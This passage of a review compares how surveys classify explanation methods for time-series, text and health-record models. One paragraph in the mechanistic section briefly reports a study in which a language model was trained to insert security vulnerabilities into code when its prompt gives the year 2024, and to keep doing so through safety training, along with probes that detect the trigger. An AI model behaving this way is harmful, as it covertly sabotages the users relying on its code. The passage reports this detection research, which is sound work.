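Shickel and Rashidi classify explanations by the question they answer, and their groups cut across these families. For example, one method might mark hours 4 to 6 as the reason for one patient's predicted risk of 70 per cent, while another might find that a filter in the network responds to falls such as 110, 96 and 88. Both explanations consist of subsequences, but Shickel and Rashidi class the first as sequential saliency and the second as network analysis.

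Sorting explanation methods by the unit of input they show leaves no separate category for methods that analyze the network itself. Cho and colleagues, for example, find the most active nodes of a convolutional network and cluster the pieces of the input that activate them. Theissler and colleagues classify this method under proper subsequences, although it describes what parts of the network respond to.

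But their scheme includes explanations that fit none of Shickel and Rashidi's three groups: a characteristic pattern in the patient's record, a similar patient, or a version of the record that would have received a different prediction. The remaining family, "other", contains methods that don't fit the rest. One learns formulas in temporal logic, which could express a rule such as "blood pressure stays below 100 for at least two hours". Another looks for faults in aircraft by graphing which signals help to predict which others. A graph that differs from the one for normal operation suggests a fault.

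Such graphs can show that patterns depend on each other, which scores cannot. Peter and colleagues give the example of right bundle branch block, a heart condition with characteristic patterns in two leads of the electrocardiogram, V1 and V6. A heat map can mark both patterns but cannot show the dependence between them, which Peter and colleagues say would take an additional dimension of explanation.

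### Shapelets

A shapelet is a short pattern that helps to tell classes apart. Ye and colleagues introduced shapelets as part of a decision tree, in which each branch asks how closely a series matches one pattern. The distance between a series *x* and a shapelet *s* of length *l* is the smallest distance at any position:

dist(*x*, *s*) = min<sub>i</sub> √[ Σ<sub>j=1…l</sub> (*x*<sub>i+j−1</sub> − *s*<sub>j</sub>)² ]

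Suppose the shapelet is the typical fall in blood pressure, 112, 98 and 86. Sliding it along the patient's record gives four distances.

| Hours | Blood pressure | Distance from the shapelet |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 124, 122, 121 | 44.1 |
| 2–4 | 122, 121, 110 | 34.7 |
| 3–5 | 121, 110, 96 | 18.0 |
| 4–6 | 110, 96, 88 | 3.5 |

The patient's distance is the smallest of these, 3.5. For a stable patient with readings of 118, 119, 117, 118, 116 and 117, the smallest distance is 36.3. A tree with a threshold of 20 would put the two patients on different branches.

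Training chooses the shapelet and threshold that separate the classes best, as measured by information gain. For example, if five patients died and five survived, a threshold that separates the two groups completely has a gain of 1 bit. If one patient from each group falls on the wrong side, the gain is 0.28 bits.

With *k* shapelets, each series becomes a list of *k* distances, which any classifier can use. This step, called the shapelet transform, can improve accuracy and reduce training time, but it discards the position of the match. A fall in blood pressure in the first hour would look the same as one in the last. The Localized Random Shapelets method can add the position back, so a user can see whether the timing of the pattern matters or only its presence.

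The choice of distance also matters. A patient whose blood pressure fell from 130 to 116 to 104 had the same fall as the shapelet, but 18 points higher. The formula gives this run a distance of 31.2, close to the stable patient's 36.3. Subtracting each run's average before comparing would reduce the distance to zero, but the classifier could no longer distinguish dangerously low pressure from high pressure that is coming down. Both versions are valid, so a doctor who sees the shapelet on a screen needs to know which one the classifier uses.

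Researchers first cut shapelets from the training data and later let training adjust their values freely. Learned shapelets can be more accurate but may not resemble any real series. Some methods therefore train a second network to distinguish shapelets from real pieces of the data, and penalize the shapelets it can distinguish. Theissler and colleagues note that adding such networks makes the whole procedure harder to understand. Series with several variables are also difficult, because a multivariate shapelet by definition covers the same time span in every variable, but heart rate may start to change well before blood pressure does.

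A classifier that decides by a series' distances to shapelets uses the same shapelets it displays, so the explanation is faithful by design. This isn't guaranteed when shapelets are used to explain another model. LASTS, for example, trains a shapelet-based tree to imitate a black-box classifier on artificial series similar to the one being explained. The tree produces rules about which patterns a series must or must not contain for a given prediction, and these rules are faithful only to the extent that the tree imitates the classifier accurately.

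There is little evidence on whether people understand shapelets. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data* (Rojat, Puget and colleagues, 2021) lists five classifiers, three based on shapelets and two on SAX, and records no evaluation of their explanations.

### Prototypes drawn from data

A prototype explains a prediction by comparison with a typical case. Theissler and colleagues define it as an instance that represents a set of other instances and receives the same prediction as all of them. For example, a doctor might see a patient's high-risk rating next to the record of an earlier high-risk patient whose blood pressure fell in the same way. The definition doesn't specify what "represents" means, but the choice of prototype depends on it, because every patient the model rates as high-risk meets the condition about predictions.

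The prototype can be a real record or an artificial one, such as the average of a cluster. Averages are risky for time series. If one patient's heart rate runs 80, 120, 80, 80 and another's runs 80, 80, 120, 80, the average is 80, 100, 100, 80. Both patients had a short, sharp spike, but the "typical" patient has a longer, milder rise that neither of them had. (The class prototypes of network analysis are a different kind.)

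Many methods build prototypes into a neural network. The network turns the series into an internal list of numbers, compares that list with the stored prototypes and classifies the series by the similarities. Gee and colleagues trained such a model to keep its prototypes diverse, so they do not all show the same kind of patient. P2ExNet uses several short prototypes instead of one for the whole series, and is only slightly less accurate than models without prototypes.

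These explanations show the doctor two similar curves, but the network compared two lists of internal numbers and may have found the records similar for a reason that the curves don't show. Theissler and colleagues make the same objection, noting that the networks used to find prototypes remain unexplained. They also criticize most of this work for assuming that prototypes are interpretable and measuring only their standard properties.

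### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual for an input *x* and a classifier *f* is an altered input *x*′ that gets a different prediction (*f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*)), differs minimally from *x*, and is plausible. One run of the model is enough to check the first condition, but whether the other two hold depends on how one measures difference and plausibility.

Suppose the hospital's software raises an alarm when the predicted risk exceeds 50 per cent, and either of two changes to the blood pressure would have prevented the alarm.

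| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Hour 5 | Hour 6 | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 124 | 122 | 121 | 110 | 96 | 88 | – |
| Change A | 129 | 127 | 126 | 115 | 101 | 93 | 12.2 |
| Change B | 124 | 122 | 121 | 110 | 106 | 100 | 15.6 |

Change A is minimal by the usual distance, but it alters every hour. Change B alters only two hours, so it is minimal if we count altered readings instead. It also lets the doctor say that the alarm would not have sounded if the blood pressure had stayed at 100 or above.

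Plausibility excludes changes that alter the prediction but could not happen. Without this condition, a search may produce an adversarial example, a series with tiny disturbances that change the model's prediction but mean nothing to a doctor. It may also combine values that cannot occur together. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series*, García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete (2025) warn of scenarios with sustained high inflation, zero interest rates and zero unemployment, which might change a model's forecast but would be economically absurd.

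A counterfactual shows that one particular change to the input would have been enough to alter the model's output. The model may also have relied on other parts of the input; for example, a lower heart rate might have prevented the alarm too.

Native Guide, by Delaney and colleagues, keeps its counterfactuals plausible by using parts of real series. It finds the nearest unlike neighbour, which is the most similar training series from a different class, and replaces the original series' most important subsequence with the corresponding one from the neighbour. It often identifies that subsequence using importance scores from another explanation method, so unreliable scores may lead it to replace more than necessary. Delaney and colleagues evaluated closeness, sparsity, plausibility and diversity numerically, but Theissler and colleagues note that Delaney's team had not tested the method with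 users.

For series with several variables, CoMTE, by Ates and colleagues, also picks a real series from another class, called a distractor, but substitutes whole variables from it and looks for the fewest substitutions that change the prediction. The intensive-care record has three vital signs, so there are only seven possible sets of substitutions. With 50 variables there would be about 10<sup>15</sup>, so CoMTE uses a heuristic search. The explanation might be that the patient would not have triggered the alarm with the distractor's blood pressure. That is easy to understand, but it doesn't show which hours mattered. The altered record also combines a calm patient's blood pressure with this patient's racing heart, and the two may never occur together even though each is real.

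### Six ways to generate a counterfactual

Schlegel and Seidl (2026), in *What-If Explanations Over Time*, reviewed 26 methods and divided them by how they generate counterfactuals. (Schlegel also co-wrote the 2022 classification by unit.) The oldest approach, which Wachter and colleagues introduced for data in tables, minimizes a sum of the form

loss(*f*(*x*′), target class) + λ dist(*x*, *x*′)

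The first term rewards reaching the target class, and the second keeps the change small. The table summarizes the six families and some of the survey's ratings.

| Family | How it finds *x*′ | Coherent over time | Few changes | Realistic | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization | Minimizes a sum like the one above | Low–medium | Low | Low–medium | Low |
| Evolutionary | Mutates and recombines many candidates | High | High | Medium–high | High |
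| Instance-based | Adapts real series | High | Medium–high | High | Medium |
| Latent space | Alters a compressed version, then decodes it | High | Medium | High | Medium–high |
| Segment-based | Alters only runs of consecutive values | Very high | High | High | Medium |
| Hybrid | Combines several of these | High | High | High | Medium–high |

Most methods find a counterfactual nearly every time one exists, so they differ in the quality of the counterfactuals they find. In Schlegel and Seidl's own trials, evolutionary methods altered as little as 10 per cent of a series (like change B above), while unconstrained optimization could alter more than 70 per cent of the time points by very small amounts (like change A). However, evolutionary methods can take minutes or even hours to produce one explanation.

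The ratings are less reliable than they look in the table. Schlegel and Seidl based them on published results and their own judgement rather than on a common test. The high ratings for hybrid methods cover four quite different designs, including one that uses symbolic rules and one that trains a generative network.

A series from FordA, a dataset of car-sensor readings, illustrates the differences between the methods. An optimization method might shift the whole curve slightly downwards, and Native Guide might replace one oscillation around time 100. An evolutionary method might offer two alternatives, one that changes the same oscillation and another that changes a valley around time 250. All of these would change the prediction. Which one helps an engineer depends on whether the altered stretch corresponds to a known event or fault, and the classifier can't be used to determine that.

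Their categories also have unclear borders. They use "instance-based" for explanations built from real examples, while Theissler and colleagues use it for explanations that consist of a whole series. CoMTE takes its substitute variables from a real series, so it seems to be instance-based in Schlegel and Seidl's newer sense, but they classify it as optimization. In the survey's overview, TS-Tweaking is an optimization method and TS-CEM is segment-based, but these labels are reversed in the description of the accompanying software.

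### Explanations with two units

LEFTIST, which adapts LIME to fixed segments, is hard to place in the division by unit. It scores segments by replacing some of them with constant values or with data from other series. If each time point is then given the score of its segment, the result is an ordinary heat map, although the calculation hasn't changed. Theissler and colleagues place LEFTIST between time points and subsequences, and discuss it under time points. They value it mainly for its evaluation, which included a study with 194 participants, who found the explanations helpful.

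Schwenke and colleagues' method segments the series and converts it into symbols, trains a transformer on them, and uses two thresholds on the attention scores to decide whether to keep each data point fully, keep it partly or discard it. They then trained a classifier on the reduced series and compared its performance with that of one trained on the original. Theissler and colleagues put the method under time points because its explanation technique is attention, even though the series is segmented first. This departs from their own principle of classifying methods by the unit shown, since attention is a mechanism.

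Counterfactuals raise the same problem on a larger scale. Native Guide produces a complete series, which places it in the whole-series family, but a user will look mainly at the stretch that differs from the original. The same is true of much recent work. Of the 26 methods in Schlegel and Seidl's overview, only five are in the segment-based family, but at least five others edit subsequences, including two evolutionary ones. Recent methods have moved toward subsequences partly because single points rarely mean anything by themselves, and partly because changing one reading can produce a jump that no real process would make.

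Subsequences do not suit every model. If a classifier relies on a slow trend across the whole record, no short segment will contain the reason for its prediction, and a segment-based method may fail to find a counterfactual. Few of the methods ensure that the altered series keeps its trend or seasonal pattern.

Explanations could go further and use named concepts, such as "oscillation", instead of stretches of signal. For future work, Schlegel and Seidl suggest checking such explanations with counterfactuals. If a model supposedly relies on an oscillation, one can generate a version of the series without it and see whether the prediction changes. Such a test would help because a pattern can have a plausible name even if the model does not use it.

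### Grouping by model type

The earlier survey by Rojat and colleagues groups methods only partly by the type of model they explain, although Theissler and colleagues describe model type as the basis of the grouping. The survey has one group for convolutional networks, one for recurrent networks, a third for data-mining techniques such as SAX and fuzzy logic, and a fourth for explanations through representative examples. The fourth group contains both shapelets and prototypes, which the classification by unit separates.

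Many methods work on several types of model, which complicates classifying them by model type, though a hospital that already has a model might find it convenient to look them up that way. Rojat and colleagues describe occlusion under convolutional networks, although they mark it as model-agnostic in their summary table. They discuss transformers under recurrent networks because both can use attention, but this grouping looks more awkward now that transformers are a major family themselves.

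The surveys also disagree about individual methods. TSInsight uses a trained classifier's gradients to train an autoencoder that reproduces only the parts of a series that matter to the classifier. Theissler and colleagues classify it as a post-hoc attribution method, while Rojat and colleagues list it as a built-in attention mechanism.

Rojat and colleagues' most useful addition is a column for each method's intended audience, which can be developers, end users or decision makers. Of the 31 methods in the table, 27 are for developers. Rojat and colleagues argue that developers generally want to understand the whole model, while users want to know the reason for a prediction that affects them. Yet 11 of those 27 methods explain only single predictions, so the column may reflect who could understand a method's output more than who needs it.

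### Grouping by mechanism

García-García and colleagues sort methods for economic data mainly by how they calculate an explanation. They class integrated gradients and LRP as propagation methods, and LIME and SHAP as perturbation methods. Another category, function-based tools, covers methods that describe how the output depends on one variable across many cases.

The main example of a function-based tool is accumulated local effects (ALE). For the hospital's model, ALE would divide the range of blood pressure into intervals, such as 80 to 90 and 90 to 100. For patients whose reading lies between 80 and 90, it would calculate the prediction with the reading set to 80 and then to 90, and average the differences. Adding up these averages across the intervals gives a curve of risk against blood pressure. Because each patient's reading changes only a little, the method mostly avoids unrealistic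 combinations of variables. The curve doesn't explain a time point, a subsequence or a whole series, so a classification by unit would put ALE in the "other" family. ALE is also hard to classify by mechanism. García-García and colleagues call it function-based in their summary of the taxonomy but perturbation-based in their closing table.

Their second criterion is whether a method suits time series, meaning that it preserves dependence over time, gives stable explanations and respects the constraints of the data. This would help users, but their table has no column for it, so readers have to infer it from the listed advantages and limitations.

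Vector SHAP and WindowSHAP, two adaptations of SHAP, are both perturbation methods that calculate Shapley values. Classifying them by mechanism therefore groups them together, although a user choosing between them needs to know what each one shows. Vector SHAP shows which variables mattered by treating all the past values of one variable as a single player, as TimeSHAP does for its feature scores. WindowSHAP shows which periods mattered by treating a window of time as one player, and one version uses long windows where little happens and short ones around critical events.

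Vector SHAP also does not fit the classification by unit, because the families differ only in how much time they cover. A single score for blood pressure over the whole record does not belong with time points, patterns or typical patients. CoMTE has the same problem because it substitutes whole variables. Shickel and Rashidi's multivariate attribution at least includes the variable in its definition.

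A method's mechanism can still help users judge its reliability. García-García and colleagues cite a study by Cascarino and colleagues of recurrent networks on financial series. In that study, integrated gradients were better at showing when something important happened, and shuffling a variable's values was better at showing which variable mattered. If this holds more widely, users could choose a mechanism to suit their question. But shuffling destroys the order of a time series, so the result may partly reflect the model's response to unnatural data.

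In their August 2026 review of software, Peter and colleagues counted 51 methods: 25 gradient-based, 16 perturbation-based, 4 counterfactual and 6 others. The first two categories describe how a method works and the third describes what it produces, so a counterfactual found by following gradients could belong to two of them. Even allowing for this overlap, the established software packages include very few counterfactual methods, although Schlegel and Seidl reviewed 26.

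Peter and colleagues also found that the same method can give different explanations in different software. They applied integrated gradients to a network that detects right bundle branch block, using two software packages with the same baseline and number of steps. Across 443 electrocardiograms, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores averaged −0.14 and never exceeded 0.5 for any recording. Only one package highlighted the M-shaped wave that doctors look for. Four other methods gave identical results in both packages, so the problem may be specific to how these two implement integrated gradients. Until someone finds the cause, researchers who publish a heat map should name the software as well as the method.

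## How surveys of text models and medical records divide the same methods

Surveys of time series models classify explanation methods by the unit an explanation shows, such as an hour, a heartbeat or a whole record. Words, phrases and sentences are all easy to read, so surveys of text models mostly classify methods in other ways.

### Research themes

*Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) groups studies by research theme: the linguistic information inside a network, visualization, challenge sets, adversarial examples, and the explanation of predictions. A final group contains the remaining studies.

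Studies of linguistic information test whether a network has learned features such as tense or parts of speech, which engineers used to program into language software by hand. Belinkov and Glass sort these studies further by method, by the kind of linguistic information and by the component examined. The most common method is a probe. In one study they describe, by Vanmassenhove and colleagues, a probe identified the tense of a sentence from a translation model's internal numbers about 90 per cent of the time. Only 79 per cent of the translations had the correct tense, so some of the information was evidently lost before the output.

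A challenge set is a collection of sentences built to test particular abilities. For example, Sennrich generated nearly 100,000 pairs of translations, one correct and one with a deliberate error, such as a verb in the wrong number, and checked which one the model gave the higher probability. Challenge sets and adversarial examples show where a model fails, so they fit none of the three groups that Shickel and Rashidi use.

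The themes also separate methods that those groups keep together. Belinkov and Glass discuss gradients and attention maps under visualization, Lei and colleagues' rationales under explaining predictions, and Li and colleagues' erasure among the leftover topics. Shickel and Rashidi classify all of these as sequential saliency. Schwalbe and Finzel complain that some taxonomies only organize a survey's chapters, which seems true here. The themes reflect what researchers were working on in 2018, when few were explaining individual predictions, but they give little help in choosing a method.

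### Local or global, self-explaining or post-hoc

*A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) sorts 50 papers by the familiar distinctions between local and global explanations and between built-in and post-hoc ones. It calls built-in explanations "self-explaining" and defines them as those produced with the prediction, without a further step.

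| | Self-explaining | Post-hoc | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 35 | 11 | 46 |
| Global | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The bottom row is small partly because Danilevsky and colleagues covered only explanations that justify predictions to an end user. They left out work on a model's general behaviour, which includes most network analysis.

The columns are less distinct than the definitions suggest. Gradient saliency appears in both, although the gradient is calculated after the prediction. "Self-explaining" describes only when an explanation is produced, so attention counts as self-explaining even though its faithfulness is still disputed.

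Their more useful contribution is to separate the technique that produces an explanation from the way a user sees it. They found five techniques:

- Feature importance (29 papers) scores words or other features.
- Surrogate models (8 papers) imitate the original model.
- Declarative induction (7 papers) produces rules, trees or short programs.
- Example-driven methods (3 papers) show similar texts.
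- Provenance-based methods (3 papers) show some or all of the steps that led to the answer.

A user might see the result as a heat map, a rule or a sentence. The scheme records whether a heat map came from an attention layer or a surrogate model, which sorting by output alone would miss. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses nearly the same two basic distinctions, with "in-built" in place of "self-explaining".

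### How abstract the explanation is

A heat map can only point to words in the text, while an explanation written as a sentence can also use ideas that the text doesn't contain. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) uses this difference as its main principle for ordering ten kinds of explanation, roughly from least to most abstract. The examples below are invented for the review "The soup was good, not bad".

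| Covers | Kind of explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One text | Input features | "Good" has the highest score |
| | Adversarial examples | Misspelling "good" makes the verdict negative |
| | Influential examples | Three training reviews affected this prediction most |
| | Counterfactuals | "The soup was bad, not good" would be negative |
| | Natural language | "The reviewer enjoyed the soup" |
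| One class | Concepts | Praise of the food helps to explain positive verdicts |
| The whole model | Vocabulary | The model treats "soup" and "broth" as similar |
| | Ensemble | These ten reviews are representative of the model |
| | Linguistic information | The model has learned parts of speech |
| | Rules | Replacing "was" with "is" often changes the verdict |

A second ordering, shown in the columns, ranks methods by how much information they need, from the model's outputs alone, through training data and gradients, to full access to its internals. SHAP and integrated gradients are therefore in the same row but different columns. A hospital with proprietary software could check the outputs-only column to find methods it can use. This is more precise than asking whether a method requires a change to the model.

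Madsen and colleagues argue that abstract explanations are usually easier to understand but may reflect the model less closely. This is plausible, because a sentence has to leave out more of the calculation than a list of scores does. But the argument is general and doesn't rest on measurements, and a low-abstraction method such as attention can be unfaithful too. They also concede that the order is approximate. For example, printing all of a model's weights would be a global explanation with almost no abstraction.

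### Mechanistic work as a class of its own

Surveys of large language models have not agreed on one way to classify explanation methods. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) says that no universal taxonomy exists and lists attention-based, gradient-based, feature-attribution and example-based methods. These categories overlap, since a gradient method can also attribute a prediction to features. None of the four is specifically for studies of a model's internal parts.

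*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sorts methods by whether they explain a model through its input, the knowledge inside it, or its training samples. The first two categories roughly match saliency and network analysis in the three-group scheme, which has no place for the third. Methods in that category could show, for instance, that a model's answer depends on a few documents it was trained on.

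Two other surveys from 2026 do give mechanistic work its own class, but they draw its border differently. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 papers on what language models know about syntax. They used three classes:

- Behavioural studies look at outputs, for example whether a model finds "Many girls insulted themselves" more probable than the same sentence with "herself".
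- Probing studies test whether a layer contains grammatical information.
- Mechanistic studies investigate the model's internal dynamics.

One survey counted 140 papers as mechanistic, including papers that also used probes or behavioural tests. These were the two most common techniques in the mechanistic class. Only 19 per cent of studies used interventions. In one of them, Ferrando and Costa-jussà examined how the model Gemma 2B matches verbs to their subjects. When they shifted its activations for Spanish sentences towards those for English ones, the predicted verb switched between singular and plural.

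*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a mechanistic analysis must examine the model's internals and support causal claims by intervening on them. It compares four families of methods: behavioural, input attribution, concept-based and mechanistic. Probes belong to the concept-based family and become mechanistic only when researchers use what a probe finds to change the model.

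Under Barez and colleagues' definition, a probe that only detects what triggers a behaviour is not mechanistic, yet they cite a study of such probes in their case for looking inside models. They also cite the earlier work behind it, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues later used simple probes to predict whether the trigger was active, with an AUC above 0.99. Barez and colleagues do list sparse autoencoders as mechanistic, but they warn that many of the extracted features may play no causal role.

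Mechanistic work also has classifications of its own. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) labels each paper by the component it studies, the method for locating that component and the method for steering it. *Mechanist* (2026), a system that plans and runs such experiments, organizes 32 methods into eleven families. Some of them only rank components, for instance by finding unusually large values, and *Mechanist* notes that a high rank does not establish that the model needs the component. In practice, the mechanistic class contains most research on a model's internals, whether or not it meets the causal standard. It is therefore broader than Shickel and Rashidi's network analysis, which does not cover interventions.

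### Reasons the model writes in words

Language models can also explain their answers in prose. This explanation, called a written reason, is generated by the model itself or by a companion model. For the intensive-care patient, it might read, "The risk is high because blood pressure is falling while the heart rate rises, which suggests shock." The model may write it before, with or after its answer.

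Such a sentence fits none of the three groups. It isn't network analysis, because it doesn't describe what a unit of the network responds to. Sequential saliency and multivariate attribution both assign scores to parts of the input. Marking the readings that the sentence mentions could turn it into scores, but this would lose the claim that the two trends matter together, and it would leave out "shock", which isn't in the record. A written reason is also an output of the model, so one can ask which parts of the record led the model to write it.

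Researchers worked on natural-language explanations long before current language models. Belinkov and Glass mention systems trained to produce an explanation alongside each prediction, and note that the human-written explanations needed to train them are hard to collect. The surveys disagree about how to classify natural-language explanations. Madsen and colleagues give them their own row, while Danilevsky and colleagues treat natural language as a way to present an explanation that another technique has produced.

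Separating an explanation's technique from the sentence that presents it works well for QUINT, a question-answering system that fills in a sentence template with the query pattern and database entries it used. The sentence reports steps the system took. A freely generated reason has no such record behind it, so there may be no separate technique for the sentence to present. Danilevsky and colleagues still had to choose one, and they listed CAGE, a system by Rajani and colleagues that trains a language model on explanations written by people, as a self-explaining surrogate model. Madsen and colleagues list CAGE as post-hoc. *INTERACTION* (2022), which generates explanations of whether one sentence follows from another, describes its own approach as declarative induction, the technique that Danilevsky and colleagues illustrate with rules, trees and programs.

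Barez and colleagues treat work on models that interpret themselves as one of six research orientations, separate from their four families. Another orientation is studying how models change during training.

The usual scores for generated explanations are weak evidence of faithfulness. Of the 50 papers that Danilevsky and colleagues reviewed, 32 had no evaluation or only an informal one, 12 compared explanations with a reference answer, and 9 asked people to judge them (some did both). The comparisons for generated text often used BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words two texts share. A high score means that the model's explanation is close to what a person would have written, which is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

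A better test changes the input and checks whether the reasons change with the answer. Suppose researchers add a line about the patient's insurance to 100 records, and the predicted risk moves substantially in 40 of them. If the written reason mentions insurance in only 12 of those 40, then in the other 28, or 70 per cent, it omits a factor that affected the answer. The test can catch omissions only for factors that researchers think to add, and a reason that mentions insurance could still be wrong about how the model used it.

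Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is a partial exception, because the model can use that text when it produces the answer. Pan and colleagues found that such reasoning receives most of the attribution score, which suggests that the answer depends heavily on it. However, the model may have written the reasoning because of something it never mentions.

Danilevsky and colleagues raise the related question of how much of the process an explanation covers. One system for mathematical word problems shows the sequence of operations that gave the answer, but not how it derived those operations from the text. Another adds sentences describing the reasoning behind each step, which cover more of the process if they are true.

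### Surveys of health-record models

Medical surveys mostly take their categories from the wider field of explainable AI. Tjoa and Guan (2019), in *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, grouped methods into categories ranging from those that provide "obviously" interpretable information to studies of complex patterns, then applied the same categories to medicine. Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare*, reviewed methods from the viewpoint of attribution and discussed which situations each one suits.

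*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) used Ali and colleagues' three-category scheme. It found post-hoc methods in 51 papers, explanations that use the model itself in 23, and data explainability in 20. Data explainability helps users understand the underlying data, so a chart of the patients in a training set could count as an explanation even though it doesn't show how the model treats them.

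*A reinforcement learning-guided interpretable method for postoperative sepsis prediction* uses categories closer to those of the text surveys. Its overview of medical work divides post-hoc methods into feature analysis, saliency, proxies (surrogates), explanation by case and explanation by text, the last of which covers written reasons.

None of these main divisions separates medical code sequences from series of vital signs. Caterson, Lewin and Williamson (2024), in *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research*, limited their review to one data format, tabular records, and included 76 of the 3,220 publications they found. In a table with one row per patient, a diabetes code and the latest blood pressure are two columns, and the order of events is lost unless someone adds a column for it.

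Shickel and Rashidi count discrete sequences and time series separately, but their groups mix the two. RETAIN, which uses medical codes, and DeepSOFA, which uses vital signs, both appear under attention in multivariate attribution. Some models use both kinds of data, which would make a strict separation difficult. For example, RAIM, by Xu and colleagues, uses codes and physiological signals to predict deterioration and length of stay in intensive care.

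The distinction between medical codes and measurements such as vital signs still matters when researchers test an explanation. Deleting the diabetes code from a patient's history leaves a history that another patient could have, whereas deleting a heart rate leaves a gap, and the result can depend on how the researcher fills it. A deletion score for codes is therefore hard to compare with one for vital signs, even if the method is the same. According to *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*, recent reviews of explanation methods for health records found notable differences between studies and a lack of rigorous evaluation. A survey that separated the two kinds of data would at least show readers which results they can compare.

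### Six methods under three schemes

The table places six methods under the three-group scheme, Theissler and colleagues' division by unit, and the scheme based on abstraction. "Inferred" marks a placement that follows from a scheme's definitions or from its treatment of a similar method.

| Method | Shickel and Rashidi | Theissler and colleagues | Madsen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | Sequential saliency | Time points | Input features |
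| RETAIN | Multivariate attribution | Time points (inferred) | Input features (inferred) |
| Relevance propagation | Multivariate attribution | Time points | Input features (inferred) |
| Sparse autoencoders | Network analysis (inferred) | Subsequences (inferred) | No clear place |
| Counterfactuals | No place | Whole series | Counterfactuals |
| Written reasons | No place | Other (inferred) | Natural language |

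The top three methods all score parts of the input, so two of the schemes keep them together. Only Shickel and Rashidi separate gradient saliency from the rest. They put relevance propagation under multivariate attribution because it can score separate variables. But a gradient also scores every variable at every time step, so by the same test gradient saliency would belong there too. Danilevsky and colleagues' scheme would instead separate RETAIN, which produces its attention weights along with its prediction, from methods that need another pass through the network.

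Sparse autoencoders fit best in schemes that have a group for the model's parts. In the division by unit, their placement depends on how their features are displayed. A feature shown through the stretches of signal that activate it most would count as a subsequence, like the clustered pieces in Cho and colleagues' method. In the abstraction scheme, the closest row is linguistic information, but the probes in that row look for a property chosen in advance, while an autoencoder produces features that someone has to name afterwards.

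The two schemes group counterfactuals differently. Theissler and colleagues put them in the same family as prototypes, because both can consist of a complete series. The abstraction scheme gives them a separate row, because showing what would have to change is different from showing which example is typical. A doctor who wants to know how the alarm could have been avoided needs that distinction.

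Explanations written as sentences would fall into Theissler and colleagues' "other" family, along with rules in temporal logic. A rule such as "Blood pressure stays below 100 for at least two hours" can look much like a sentence from a language model, but software can check the rule against every record, whereas a language model may produce a different reason each time it is given the same patient's record.

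## Methods that fall between the groups

Shickel and Rashidi acknowledge that some techniques fit more than one of their groups, and their rule is to list such a technique in each. They do this for attention, but they list relevance propagation and surrogate models only under multivariate attribution, even though they note that both can also provide sequential saliency. A reader who wants to know which words mattered to a text classifier would look under sequential saliency and miss relevance propagation, although Arras and colleagues had used it for that purpose.

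Relevance propagation is easier to classify than surrogates, because adding up its scores for all the variables at each time step gives a score for that time step.

### Mimic learning and other surrogates

The main example under model approximation is mimic learning. Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2015), in *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain*, used the records of 398 children with acute respiratory failure in intensive care. Each record held 27 fixed facts, such as the admission diagnosis, and 21 variables recorded daily for four days. One task was to predict which children would die within 60 days, as 80 of them did. The simpler version of the method has three steps:

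1. Train a neural network on the records and outcomes.
2. Run the network on each record and keep its predicted probability, such as 0.83.
3. Train gradient-boosted trees to reproduce those probabilities from the original records.

Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the error that remains after the earlier ones. If the network predicts 0.83 and the trees so far add up to 0.60, the next tree is fitted to the remaining 0.23. Che and colleagues added only a tenth of each correction, so the new total would be about 0.623. They used up to 100 trees with at most eight end points each.

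The probabilities contain more information than the outcomes. Two children who died might have had predicted risks of 0.55 and 0.95, and the trees can learn that difference. In the other version of the method, a logistic regression first learns to predict the outcome from the network's last hidden layer, and the trees then learn to match its predictions.

The trees receive all four days of data at once. Each variable on each day, such as "mean airway pressure on day 1", is a separate input with its own importance score. For trees trained to imitate an LSTM's predictions of death, the highest scores were 0.058 for the day 1 change in the ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen in the air supplied, and 0.053 for mean airway pressure on day 1. Each score belongs to a variable at a particular time, which explains why Shickel and Rashidi chose multivariate attribution. But the scores describe the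 trees' behaviour over all the children. To explain one child's prediction, a doctor would have to follow that child's path through up to 100 trees.

The table gives the AUC for two tasks. The second was to identify children with 14 or fewer days off the ventilator, a poor outcome.

| Model | Death | Few ventilator-free days |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees trained on the outcomes | 0.723 | 0.763 |
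| LSTM | 0.773 | 0.772 |
| Boosted trees imitating the LSTM | 0.767 | 0.736 |
| Single tree imitating the LSTM | 0.712 | 0.690 |
| Feedforward network | 0.729 | 0.776 |
| Boosted trees imitating the feedforward network | 0.757 | 0.784 |
| Single tree imitating the feedforward network | 0.668 | 0.677 |

The standard deviations range from about 0.04 to 0.08, so most of the differences are small. A single tree is far easier to read than 100, but it was clearly less accurate.

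The AUC measures how well the trees predict the children's outcomes, not how closely they imitate the network. The boosted trees that imitated the feedforward network were more accurate than the network on both tasks, so they can't have copied it exactly. Even if their predictions closely matched the network's, the trees might use different variables. For example, the network might rely on the oxygenation index, which doctors calculate partly from mean airway pressure, while the trees use the pressure itself. Che and colleagues say that clinical experts validated the features and rules, which is evidence that they are plausible.

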